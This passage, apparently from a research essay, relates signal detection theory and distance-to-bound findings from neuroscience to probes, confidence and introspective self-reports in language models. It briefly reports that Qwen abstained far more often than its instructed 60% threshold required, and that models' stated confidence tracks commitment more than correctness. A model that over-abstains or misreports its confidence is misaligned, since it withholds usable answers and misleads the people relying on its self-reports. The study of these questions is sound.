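Signal detection theory models a choice between two possibilities when the evidence is noisy. Suppose a woman has to say whether a picture shows something animate, meaning that it can move by itself. The picture produces internal evidence, x, which averages d′/2 for animate pictures and −d′/2 for inanimate ones. If x is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 for each kind of picture, and both kinds are equally common, the log-odds that the picture is animate are d′ times x. Her best rule is to answer "animate" when x is above zero. The farther x is from zero, the less ambiguous the evidence.

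This matches the earlier formula for an LDA probe, with x as the whitened distance and d′ as the class separation D. Ritchie and Carlson point out that an LDA classifier that projects brain activity onto a single axis makes the same assumptions as this observer and applies the same rule. The classifier's distance is therefore a sensible candidate for a person's evidence, but its boundary could still be in a different place from the person's.

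In many theories of reaction time, people collect evidence in small samples and respond once the running total reaches a threshold. If the total drifts at an average rate v, with random fluctuations whose variance is 1 per unit of time, and the person responds when it reaches a or −a, the mean decision time is (a/v)·tanh(av). With a = 2, drift rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 give mean times of 3.0, 1.9 and 1.0, and error rates of 12%, 1.8% and 0.03%. If the drift rate grows with distance from the boundary, responses become faster and more accurate farther from it. Ritchie and Carlson assume only that reaction time falls as distance grows, and don't specify a curve.

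### Experiments with animate and inanimate objects

In a 2014 experiment that Ritchie and Carlson describe, Carlson and colleagues used functional MRI (fMRI) to record how inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, responded to 92 pictures of faces, bodies, natural objects and artefacts. They fitted an LDA boundary between the responses to animate and inanimate pictures and measured each picture's distance from it. A separate group of people then judged as quickly as possible whether each object was animate. Their average reaction times were shorter for pictures farther from the boundary.

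Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015), in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, asked when this relation appears. They analysed magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which record the brain's magnetic fields many times a second, from 29 people who saw 24 objects, each with a letter on top. In some blocks people classified the object as animate or inanimate, and in others the letter as a vowel or a consonant. The classifier could distinguish animate from inanimate objects starting 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and performed best between 120 and 240 milliseconds. People took 469 milliseconds on average to classify the object.

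Distance from the animacy boundary predicted reaction times at many points from 60 milliseconds onwards. It did not predict how fast people classified letters in the letter task, so pictures far from the boundary did not just make people faster at everything. Distances recorded during the letter task still predicted how fast people classified the same objects in other blocks, so the relation does not depend on people preparing an "animate" or "inanimate" response during the recording. The timing and size of early peaks in the brain's response did not predict reaction times.

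Between 160 and 180 milliseconds, distance no longer predicted reaction times, although the classifier still separated the two classes accurately. The animate pictures had moved to nearly the same distance from the boundary, so there was little variation in distance to predict reaction times from. This is an empirical example of the two-cluster problem described earlier.

Ritchie and colleagues used absolute distances in the MEG study, even for pictures on the wrong side of the boundary. An animate picture far into the inanimate side therefore counted as an easy case, although under signal detection theory its evidence would be strongly misleading. Researchers working on language models can avoid this problem by making the distance positive when the activation is on the correct side and negative when it is not.

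### Separating animacy from shape

Animate and inanimate objects also tend to differ in shape, so a classifier for animacy might really detect shape. In *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019) avoided this overlap by choosing 32 pictures of pets, insects, tools and vegetables, eight of each. Half of the objects in both the animate and inanimate groups were long and bar-like, and the other half were compact and blob-like. A classifier given a summary of simple image features identified the shape of new pictures with 88% accuracy but could not identify animacy.

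Fifteen people classified the pictures by animacy, by shape, and by whether the object usually belongs indoors (pets and tools) or outdoors (insects and vegetables). Ritchie and Op de Beeck combined speed and accuracy into an adjusted reaction time, averaged it over the group, and correlated it with the distances measured from each person's brain activity. They report excluding one person, but the degrees of freedom in their tests correspond to all 15. The table gives the average correlations, with asterisks marking those significantly different from zero.

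| Task | Pictures | Lateral occipital cortex | Early visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy | Animate | −0.58* | −0.13* |
| Animacy | Inanimate | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Shape | Blob-like | −0.10 | −0.32* |
| Shape | Bar-like | −0.16* | −0.17* |
| Indoors or outdoors | Indoor | −0.12* | 0.10 |
| Indoors or outdoors | Outdoor | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Lateral occipital cortex responds to objects, while early visual cortex responds mainly to simple features such as edges. The correlation of −0.58 is good evidence for the distance-to-bound approach because shape cannot easily explain it. The results for the indoor–outdoor task are much weaker. No single hyperplane separates those categories in terms of animacy and shape, so Ritchie and Op de Beeck added the distances from the animacy and shape boundaries, but the sum predicted little.

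The difference between animate and inanimate pictures is harder to explain. It also appeared in the two earlier experiments, so it is probably not peculiar to these 32 pictures. Noise doesn't seem to be the cause either. Ritchie and Op de Beeck estimated the strongest correlation that noise in the distances and reaction times would allow, and the correlation for inanimate pictures was far below it.

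One possible explanation is that people look for signs of life and answer "inanimate" when they find none. A picture's distance from the hyperplane on the inanimate side would then have little effect on the decision. The shape results fit this idea. Bar-like and blob-like objects each have their own visible features, and distance in early visual cortex predicted response speed for both.

Whatever the cause, distance from the same hyperplane can predict behaviour well on one side and barely at all on the other. This could easily happen with a truth probe, because a model might treat a statement as false merely for lack of support. Researchers should therefore report the relation between distance and behaviour separately for each side. Pooling the sides can create a correlation that neither has on its own, as in the two-cluster example.

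In early visual cortex, distance from the classifier's boundary had a correlation of −0.13 with reaction time for animate pictures, even though the classifier could not detect animacy there. Ritchie and Op de Beeck suggest that the visual properties encoded in this area affect how easily people can classify a picture, even if those properties don't reveal the category. For example, a clear outline might help people recognize both a guinea pig and a spoon.

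If that is right, distance from a boundary can predict reaction time even if people use a very different boundary. But the correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variance in reaction time, compared with about a third for animate pictures in lateral occipital cortex. Also, early visual cortex may hold some information about animacy that the classifier was too weak to find.

### The decoder's dictum

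In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the term "decoder's dictum" for the principle that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. Many neuroscientists rely on this principle, and there is a reasonable argument for it. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, roughly as a single neuron does, so the rest of the brain could plausibly read whatever a linear classifier can read from a region.

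Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reply that linear classifiers are "greedy", meaning that they use any difference between two conditions that helps to separate them, whether or not the brain uses it. In one fMRI experiment, a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area that specializes in motion. If accuracy measured representation, the specialized area would represent motion less well than primary visual cortex. Classifiers can also miss information that an area represents. Recordings from single neurons show that some face areas in monkeys strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but classifiers could not identify the face from fMRI recordings of the same areas.

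Decoding is better evidence that the brain uses information when the decoding is linked to behaviour. In 2007, Mark Williams and colleagues found that classifiers could identify an object's shape category from both early visual areas and lateral occipital cortex. The classifiers' accuracy in the early areas did not depend on whether the person answered correctly, but in lateral occipital cortex they succeeded only on trials with correct answers. This difference suggests that people's answers depended on the information in lateral occipital cortex.

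But Ritchie and colleagues argue in *Decoding the Brain* that predicting behaviour is not enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information, because a region can carry unused information that correlates with what the brain does use. They ask for a prediction that comes from a psychological model of how people turn positions in activation space into behaviour, and give distance-to-bound as one of two examples.

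Predicting reaction times is a more demanding test than classification accuracy, because researchers train the classifier only on category labels, and nothing in that training makes its distances match the order of people's reaction times. But the result from early visual cortex shows that a correlation predicted by the model can arise from something other than the category. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein themselves say that the distance-to-bound experiments are not enough to establish what the brain represents. Ritchie or Carlson co-wrote each of these studies, so replications by unconnected groups would help.

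A missing correlation is only weak evidence that people don't use the information, because, as Ritchie and Carlson note, they may use it in a way that the model leaves out, such as comparing a new object with remembered examples. If speed depended on how typical an object is, responses would be fastest for objects near the centre of their class, whereas distance-to-bound predicts even faster responses for objects beyond the centre, farther from the boundary. A researcher can distinguish the two by checking whether responses keep getting faster past the class mean.

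### Measuring confidence instead of speed

A language model has no direct counterpart to reaction time. For prompts of the same length, an ordinary transformer does the same amount of computation before its first answer token, however hard the question is. Some other networks do have response times. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained networks to judge whether a noisy cloud of dots was moving left or right (*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*). The networks could keep receiving input before responding, and like monkeys they responded faster and more accurately when the motion was clearer.

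Wispinski and colleagues also trained a logistic probe to predict a network's choice from its activations at each moment. The sign of the probe score sometimes changed before the network answered. This happened more often on hard trials, and the changes corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them. The probe's hyperplane therefore had some connection to the network's developing choice. But the researchers warn that a network that waited for one extreme sample could produce the same pattern of speed and accuracy, so the pattern does not identify the mechanism behind it.

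For language models, researchers can use confidence instead of reaction time. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer-logit difference, g, behaves like the evidence in signal detection theory. For a fixed pair of answer tokens, |g| is proportional to the distance from the output hyperplane, so the study concerns the model's final boundary. It did not measure distance to a probe's hyperplane.

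The theory behind the test is statistical decision confidence. It treats evidence as the sum of the true strength of the stimulus and some noise. The sign of the evidence determines the choice, and confidence is the probability that the choice is correct given the evidence. If g is an increasing function of this evidence, four patterns should appear:

- The model chooses A more often as the stimulus favours A more strongly.
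- The average value of g rises as the stimulus favours A more strongly.
- Among stimuli of equal strength, the model is right more often when |g| is larger.
- As the stimulus gets stronger, |g| rises on correct trials and falls on errors.

In the fourth pattern, called the folded X, errors on easy questions should lie closer to the boundary than errors on hard ones. An easy question provides a strong stimulus, which usually pushes the evidence far onto the correct side. An error then requires enough noise to cancel the stimulus, and noise that large rarely carries the evidence far past the boundary.

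A transformer gives the same logits whenever it receives the same input, so Kumaran and colleagues created the noise by making many images of equal strength that differed in irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a shape. In the contrast task, the model saw two patches of visual noise and had to say which had the higher contrast. In other tasks, it had to say which of two circles was larger or whether a shape was more angular or round. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3, though not every model did every task.

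Qwen showed all four patterns in all three visual tasks. In the contrast task, increasing the contrast difference by 0.1 raised |g| by about 0.81 on correct trials and lowered it by about 0.11 on errors (slopes of +8.08 and −1.11). The AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct was 0.864 using stimulus strength alone, 0.907 using |g| alone, and 0.926 using both.

The other models gave similar results, except that Gemma 3's errors in the contrast task had a flat slope instead of a falling one. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Gemma 4's size judgements because they were close to chance.

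The patterns also appeared in a task without images, in which Qwen and Gemma 3 judged which of two cities has more people. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, and the true ratio of the populations poorly predicted its individual answers. But its |g| still rose with the ratio on correct trials (a slope of +0.304) and fell on errors (−0.145). For Gemma 3, the slopes were +0.678 and −0.589. This result is closest to the running case because the models had to rely on what they had learned about the world.

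The main test of the third pattern controlled only roughly for difficulty, by sorting questions into four levels of stimulus strength. Some questions within a level were still easier than others, which could make |g| look more informative than it is. This probably matters little, because the effect of |g| hardly changed when Kumaran and colleagues also controlled for the exact population ratio in Gemma 3's answers.

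In a further experiment, Qwen received one of its earlier answers to a contrast question and had to either submit it or abstain. Its instructions were to abstain if it estimated that the answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct. Low values of |g| predicted abstention better than low stimulus strength did (AUROC 0.840 versus 0.796). Qwen abstained 87.7% of the time, and the answers it submitted were 99.95% accurate, compared with 92.2% for all its answers. The answers it withheld were still 91.2% accurate, so it abstained far more often than the 60% threshold called for.

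Results were less clear for questions about blurred pictures of three-dimensional scenes, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects. At a given level of blur, answers were still more often correct when |g| was larger. But on errors, |g| stayed roughly flat or rose slightly as the pictures became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues do not count this against the theory, because blur removes evidence without favouring either answer, so the theory makes no definite prediction. That is fair, but it means the folded X can test a margin only where the researcher controls how strongly the input favours each answer. The gradually weakened passage meets this condition reasonably well.

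Even where all four patterns appear, they show only that |g| puts cases in the right order. The same |g| could mean 90% accuracy for one kind of question and 70% for another. Comparing margins between kinds of question therefore requires measuring accuracy at each value of |g| for each kind.

### Category boundaries inside the model

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for category boundaries in activations instead of outputs. In people, categorical perception means that two stimuli on opposite sides of a boundary are easier to tell apart than two equally different stimuli on the same side. Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into short sentences and measured how far apart their activations were in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters.

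Activations for two numbers generally lay farther apart the more the numbers' logarithms differed. At every middle layer chosen for the main test, in all six models, the fit improved when Cacioli added a fixed extra distance between one-digit and two-digit numbers. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers. The effect was larger at 100 and absent at 15, an arbitrary control. Temperatures also showed no effect at the border between "cold" and "hot", which suggests that the extra distance comes from how numbers are written and not from having names for two categories.

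The extra distance did not guarantee that a model could name the category. When Cacioli asked whether numbers had one digit or two, only Gemma and Qwen switched answers at or near 10. The extra distance was associated with greater confidence when the models judged which of two numbers was larger. In five of the six models, |g| was higher for pairs on opposite sides of 10. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it averaged 8.39 for those pairs and 7.77 for equally distant pairs on the same side. However, one of those five models answered at chance, and the greater confidence may instead have come from an extra cue, since a two-digit number is always larger than a one-digit number.

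Cacioli then trained a probe to distinguish one-digit from two-digit numbers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and pushed activations along the probe's weight vector w. At layer 5, the largest push changed the model's confidence by 0.62, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, where the extra distance was well established, the change was 0.018, compared with 0.002 for random directions. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones doing the computation.

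That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The size of each push depended on the length of the probe's weight vector, which tends to be shorter at layers with longer activations, so the pushes at layer 16 may have been smaller. Random pushes also had less effect there. But the probe's direction had about 70 times the effect of a random one at layer 5 and only about 11 times at layer 16, so weaker pushes probably don't explain the whole decline. The probe's perfect accuracy at all the middle layers is no evidence that its direction was the right one, because it had only 17 average activations to separate.

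### Which patterns a correlate would also produce

Predicting a model's choices is a weak test of a probe, because a correlate of the variable behind those choices can predict them nearly as well. The test is even weaker if the researcher labelled the activations with the model's own answers, because the probe was then trained to predict those choices.

A correlation between distance and confidence is better evidence, because the labels contain no information about confidence. But a probe that measures only a correlate of the model's variable would also produce this correlation. In the earlier Gaussian model, where the probe score and the model's variable correlate at r, their distances from zero correlate at 0.78 when r is 0.9, 0.45 when r is 0.7 and 0.22 when r is 0.5. A moderate correlation with confidence or reaction time could therefore come from a noisy measurement of the right variable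 or a precise measurement of a correlate.

Question difficulty alone can create such a correlation. Suppose the probe score and the model's variable each equal the strength of the supporting passage plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If passage strength is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation r between the score and the variable is 0.8, and the correlation between the two distances is 0.60. Yet the researcher would learn nothing more about the model from the probe than from reading the passage.

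If passage strength is held fixed, this kind of probe's distance will no longer predict whether the model's answer agrees with the passage, but the distance from a probe that measures the model's own variable still will. The folded X also distinguishes the two kinds of probe. The table shows the average distance from zero on trials where the model's answer goes against the passage, for probes whose noise is identical, partly related or unrelated to the noise in the model's variable.

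| Passage strength | Share of errors | Identical noise | Noise correlation of 0.5 | Unrelated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 0.98 | 2.02 |

As the passage gets stronger, the probe's distance on errors falls if the probe measures the model's variable, but rises exactly as it does on correct answers if the probe measures only the strength of the passage. A probe partly related to the model's variable gives a slope in between, which could look like the flat slope that Gemma 3 showed for contrast. Errors become rare as passages get stronger, so the researcher would need thousands of statements to measure the slope well.

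To run this test, a researcher would write many passages of about equal strength for each statement, then record the probe's distance, the answer-logit difference and the model's answer. Walsh and Barkett's results on bets show why matching the passages' strength matters.

If a layer holds a faithful copy of the model's variable that later layers ignore, a probe trained on the copy will predict choices, confidence and errors as well as a probe trained on the original. Behavioural patterns therefore cannot rule out that a probe was trained on a copy, and only an intervention can distinguish the two cases.

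Strong overall correlations can also come mostly from cases far from the boundary, while Williamson's argument concerns cases close to it. When r is 0.9, the correlation between the two distances is 0.78 over all activations but below 0.2 among those within half a standard deviation of the probe's hyperplane. The signed scores still correlate at about 0.5 in that range, because they also record which side each activation is on. A researcher who uses distance as a margin should therefore keep the signs and report the correlation for activations near the hyperplane separately.

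## Whether distance predicts the accuracy of a model's self-reports

If a model detects its own states less reliably in borderline cases, its self-reports should be least accurate for activations close to the hyperplane. A researcher can test this by asking the model about its state at many signed distances and plotting the share of correct reports at each one. We can work out the shape of this curve by assuming a simple reporting process, but not from Williamson's argument alone.

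### The curve for a noisy report

Suppose a model's report depends on the signed distance d plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The model reports that it treats a statement as true whenever the sum is positive. On the true side, the report is wrong only if the noise is below −d, so its accuracy is Φ(d/s), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative probability used earlier. Accuracy is 50% at the hyperplane, 69% at a distance of s/2, 84% at s and 98% at 2s. It is the same at equal distances on the false side.

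The model's reports may also switch between "true" and "false" at a cutoff other than the hyperplane. If the cutoff is a distance s into the true side, the model usually gives the wrong report for an activation s/2 into the true side. It nearly always gives the right report for an activation s/2 into the false side, which is 1.5s from the cutoff.

| Distance from the hyperplane | Cutoff at the hyperplane | Cutoff shifted by s: true side | Cutoff shifted by s: false side | Shifted cutoff, sides pooled |
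|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 69% | 31% | 93% | 62% |
| s | 84% | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 2s | 98% | 84% | 99.9% | 92% |

A difference between the two sides therefore means that the boundary is misplaced. A researcher who pooled the sides would miss this and conclude that the reports are noisier than they really are.

The fault may lie with the probe's threshold or with the model, which might tend to answer "no". Asking the reverse question separates the two. Suppose the model's reports switch at a signed distance of 0.6 when it is asked whether it takes a statement to be true, and at 0.2 when it is asked whether it takes the statement to be false. A tendency to say "no" moves the two cutoffs in opposite directions, while a misplaced hyperplane moves both the same way. The hyperplane is therefore off by 0.4, and the tendency to say "no" shifts each cutoff by 0.2.

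Errors in the probe can produce the same curve as errors in the reports. If the probe score has a correlation of 0.9 with the variable that determines the state, the earlier Gaussian model implies that perfect reports will match the probe's side only 58% of the time at a distance of 0.1 standard deviations and 85% at 0.5. A noisy reporter with an s of 0.48 standard deviations would produce the same figures.

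The researcher should therefore judge each report by the model's behaviour and use the probe only to measure distance. A model that always reports correctly then scores 100% at every distance. A noisy probe still blurs the curve of accuracy against distance, because some activations on its hyperplane are far from the model's own boundary. With the same correlation of 0.9 and a reporting noise of 0.5 standard deviations, accuracy at the hyperplane would be 73%, compared with 50% for a noiseless probe.

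Pooling statements can also create a smooth curve where none exists. Suppose the reports on each statement switch abruptly at some distance, but this distance varies between statements with a standard deviation of s. If the researcher scores each report by whether it matches the state's side of the hyperplane, the pooled curve is again Φ(d/s), even though no single report is noisy. To rule this out, she needs enough variations of each statement to fit a separate curve to it.

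### Measuring distance by what reports can discriminate

Accuracy depends only on the ratio d/s. Switching to another constant metric or covariance rescales d and s equally, so it doesn't change the curve.

The unit s also suits the argument better than the alternatives. Williamson traces the margin for error to limited powers of discrimination, and s measures how finely the reports discriminate between activations. The standard deviation under ordinary rewording instead measures how far an activation could easily have moved. A model's activations might stay 50 of those standard deviations from the hyperplane, and the model might still report its state badly because its reports are too coarse.

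Using s can be circular. If two cases count as similar whenever the model doesn't distinguish them in its reports, errors near the edge follow from the definition. The researcher can avoid this by estimating s away from the edge before she looks at any reports near it. For example, she could ask the model to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly it takes statements to be true, using two sets of passages that both leave it well inside the true side. If the sets differ by 0.4 in average signed distance and by two within-set standard deviations in average rating, then s is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

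If the estimated s is 0.2, yes-or-no reports should be 69% accurate at a distance of 0.1 and 84% accurate at 0.2. Much higher accuracy would mean that the model discriminates better at the boundary than elsewhere, as one might expect if the state and the report were connected in the way Berker describes. The prediction assumes that reporting noise is about the same at all distances, which the researcher can check by repeating the estimate on the false side.

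### Unreliability and knowledge

If the accuracy of self-reports fell towards 50% at the hyperplane, that would be good evidence that they are unreliable near it. It would not establish Williamson's claim that even correct reports there fail to express knowledge, because accuracy measures only whether reports are correct. To conclude that correct reports fall short of knowledge, we would also have to assume the safety requirement, which the critics dispute.

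Williamson's claim is also about what someone is in a position to know after doing all she can to settle the matter, and a model's answer to a single question may be far from its best effort. If the noise is independent between differently worded questions, averaging the evidence from 100 of them divides s by 10. Accuracy at a distance of half the original s then rises from 69% to nearly 100%. A band of errors that remained after averaging would be more relevant to luminosity than one that disappeared.

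Perfect accuracy right up to the boundary wouldn't refute Williamson either, because of Srinivasan's point about confidence just outside it. If the probability of "yes" fell only from 51% to 49% across the boundary, always taking the more probable answer would give perfect accuracy, but the model would be almost as confident in a false "yes" just outside the boundary as in a true "yes" just inside it.

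### Reporting labels cut from projections

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, collected nearly all the data needed for such a curve. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. For each sentence, they averaged a layer's activations over the tokens, projected the average onto a chosen axis, and assigned the label 1 if the projection was above the median and 0 if below.

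Ji-An and colleagues used 600 sentences to find the axes and another 600 for the task. One axis was the weight vector of a logistic probe for whether an action was acceptable, and the others were principal components. The model then read a series of labeled sentences and had to label a new one. The instructions described the labels as a score of "the activation of your brain".

Accuracy rose as the model was given more examples. It was highest for the logistic axis, and higher for high-variance principal components than for low-variance ones. It was well below the accuracy of an "ideal observer", a logistic regression with access to all the model's activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their activation space.

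Cutting at the median puts half of the sentences on each side, regardless of the probe's own threshold. For a principal component, there is no reason to think the model has a boundary at the median. The task therefore measures whether a model can learn a cutoff that a researcher chose, so it is more useful for studying discrimination than for studying the boundary of a state.

The effect of variance may have a simpler explanation than better monitoring of some axes. Suppose the projections are Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ, and the reports add noise with a standard deviation of s. The average accuracy is then

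1/2 + arctan(σ/s)/π,

which is 65% when σ is half of s, 75% when they are equal and 85% when σ is twice s. An axis with more variance would get more accurate reports even if the noise were identical on every axis, because fewer sentences would lie within s of the cutoff. Plotting accuracy against distance would test this explanation. If it is right, the curves for different principal components should coincide when distance is in the original activation units. The published results instead average over sentences at all distances.

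### Whether the reports require access to internal states

A model could also do this task by noticing what the labelled sentences have in common. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a test of introspection must satisfy two conditions. The first is privileged access, meaning that cues in the input must not be enough to solve the task. The second is that the model must represent its own representations, rather than just use them as it does for every task.

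To test the first condition, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the token vectors that enter the first layer, averaged over each sentence. These vectors contain no information about context or later computation. Given the same number of examples, the classifiers predicted the labels derived from the first principal component at least as well as the language model did. The researchers also shuffled the acceptable and unacceptable labels before training the logistic probe. The resulting axis had no connection to morality, and the model's accuracy at reporting labels from it fell almost to the accuracy of always giving the more common label.

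The first result is more damaging because it means that success at the task is no evidence of privileged access, although it doesn't show that the models relied on surface cues. The result with shuffled labels is less decisive, since Ji-An and colleagues also expect models to have trouble reporting axes without a clear meaning. Requiring privileged access also raises a problem. A transformer's activations are a fixed function of its input, so anyone who can run the model can recover them from the text. Privileged access can therefore only mean that the model does better than an outside observer with limited resources, and the result depends on which observer the researcher picks.

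Singh and colleagues applied a similar test to an experiment close to the running case. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models a passage that contradicted a fact they knew, such as one implying that the capital of France is Rome. They measured the relative strength of the two beliefs inside the model, sorted the cases into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from labelled examples. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. A linear classifier given only the first-layer vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 48% to 57% of the time and matched or beat the model in every comparison. A researcher who weakens a supporting passage should expect the same problem, because an outside reader can often predict from the passage which answer the model will favour.

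Injecting a vector into the activations while holding the text fixed meets the first condition by design. But a model that detects an injection may only detect that something is unusual. Lindsey's paper suggests an anomaly detector as a possible mechanism, though it would have to account for what is normal in a given prompt. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often detected an injection without being able to identify the concept, and guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

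Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered the activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the effects of prompts from injections.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on the change in the right way. They injected a concept vector at one of ten token positions, or nowhere, without changing the text. The model had to name the position or answer "none". Average accuracy on injected trials was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well. On trials without an injection,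 the models answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time.

Zou and colleagues also traced the reports to small groups of attention heads, the parts of a self-attention block that carry information between positions. One group influenced whether a model reported any position, and another influenced which position it named. When they replaced the first group's outputs with those from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often. Singh and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence about mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether the heads represent the model's state or only react to it.

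Accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same length. The Euclidean size of a change therefore doesn't determine whether a model can report it, which is another reason to measure distance by how well the model's reports can be used to distinguish between internal states.

A state can also be easy to read with a probe when the model can't report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences and tested how accurately the model and a linear probe identified the altered sentence. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the probe was 98.3% accurate, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe was 99.1% accurate and the model was 89.6% accurate. The model's accuracy dropped to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected vectors of the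 same relative strength six layers later.

The probe succeeded 37.2% of the time even on an untrained network, so the information was present without any learning. These injections were four times as long as a typical activation. For ordinary activations, a large distance from the hyperplane may be even less informative about what a model can report.

### Ratings before and after the question

Injected vectors are artificial, so it also matters whether models can report states that arise in ordinary conversation. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared probe scores for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with numerical self-reports in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another language model that played the user.

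For each state, they gave the model opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad, and took the difference between the mean activations. They divided each entry of this difference by the variance of the corresponding activation entry under a single instruction, which gives an LDA probe that ignores correlations between entries. After every turn, they used a separate copy of the conversation to ask a question such as how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9". The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

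They read the probe over the model's last response, before the question, and again at the token just before the model gave its rating. The four states and eight models make 32 pairs. The score from before the question was significantly and positively associated with the rating in 13 pairs, where it explained an average of 2.0% of the rating's variance. The score from after the question was significantly and positively associated with the rating in 19 pairs and explained 13.6%.

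These averages cover different sets of pairs and leave out those without a positive association, so both overstate how well the probe predicts ratings in general. In the four pairs with a positive association at the same token before the model's next ordinary reply, the score there explained only 1.5% of the variance, so reading a single token instead of a whole response does not explain the increase.

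The rating question also moved the score. The score at the start of the rating differed from the score at the start of the next ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far. In the median pair, the standard deviation of the scores was about a fifth as large after a rating question as at the start of ordinary replies. A hyperplane through the middle of the ordinary scores would have had nearly all the activations after the question on one side, with almost none close to the hyperplane.

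Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking about a state disturbs it. They may be right, but the shift could reflect the task of producing a digit more than any change in wellbeing. The question cannot change the activations that came before it, and the activation at the start of the rating is a new one, which the model is using to produce the digit. The question about length had the same effect, which supports this explanation. Martorell and Bianchi tested the probes at the start of ordinary replies, where the scores were moderately related to those over the reply, but a probe may not measure the same thing at the start of a number.

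The stronger association after the question calls for similar caution, because the model computes its rating from the activation measured there. Martorell and Bianchi note that the probe may therefore partly detect the number the model is about to give. They found no strong evidence that the rating drew on the earlier activations through attention.

Steering the models along each probe's direction changed the rating significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs, so these directions do affect ratings. But the effect was not specific to the state in question. The rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating changed by 0.77 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the interest score, but by only 0.10 for each standard deviation of the wellbeing score. A model's ratings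 of its own state were also almost as closely associated with its ratings of the user as with its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models did not show a stronger association before the question or a closer match between ratings and their own probes.

These probes have no bias term and therefore no decision boundary, and the study doesn't measure accuracy at different distances. Each question had only one wording, and the models ran at reduced numerical precision. Still, the results are a serious warning against measuring distance after asking the question. Researchers should measure it from an activation before the question, even though this will probably weaken the relationship.

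### Confidence reports and correctness probes

Confidence is the self-report researchers study most, and it is a case where a probe and a report can concern different things. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes distinguished a model's correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. Methods based on the model's outputs, including the probability it assigned to its answer being true, reached only 0.44 to 0.64.

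Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the directions of two linear probes. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts when the prompt asked only for the answer. The other predicted the confidence the model stated when the prompt asked only for its confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity of the probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

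This does not by itself mean that the two scores are unrelated, as the earlier example with two equal entries showed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. When Miao and Ungar used differences between mean activations instead, the similarity reached +0.26 for prompts that asked only for confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 for prompts that asked the model to solve the problem and rate its confidence together. The similarity therefore depends on both the kind of probe and the prompt. The correlation between the two scores over the same questions would better measure whether stated confidence reflects likely accuracy.

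Steering gives clearer evidence that the confidence direction affects the model's reports. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, pushing activations one way along it lowered the average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to 18%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 86%.

A model's stated confidence may be a fairly good report of how committed it is to its answer, even if it is a poor report of accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. According to Tran's (2026) summary of the study in *Not One Belief*, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness.

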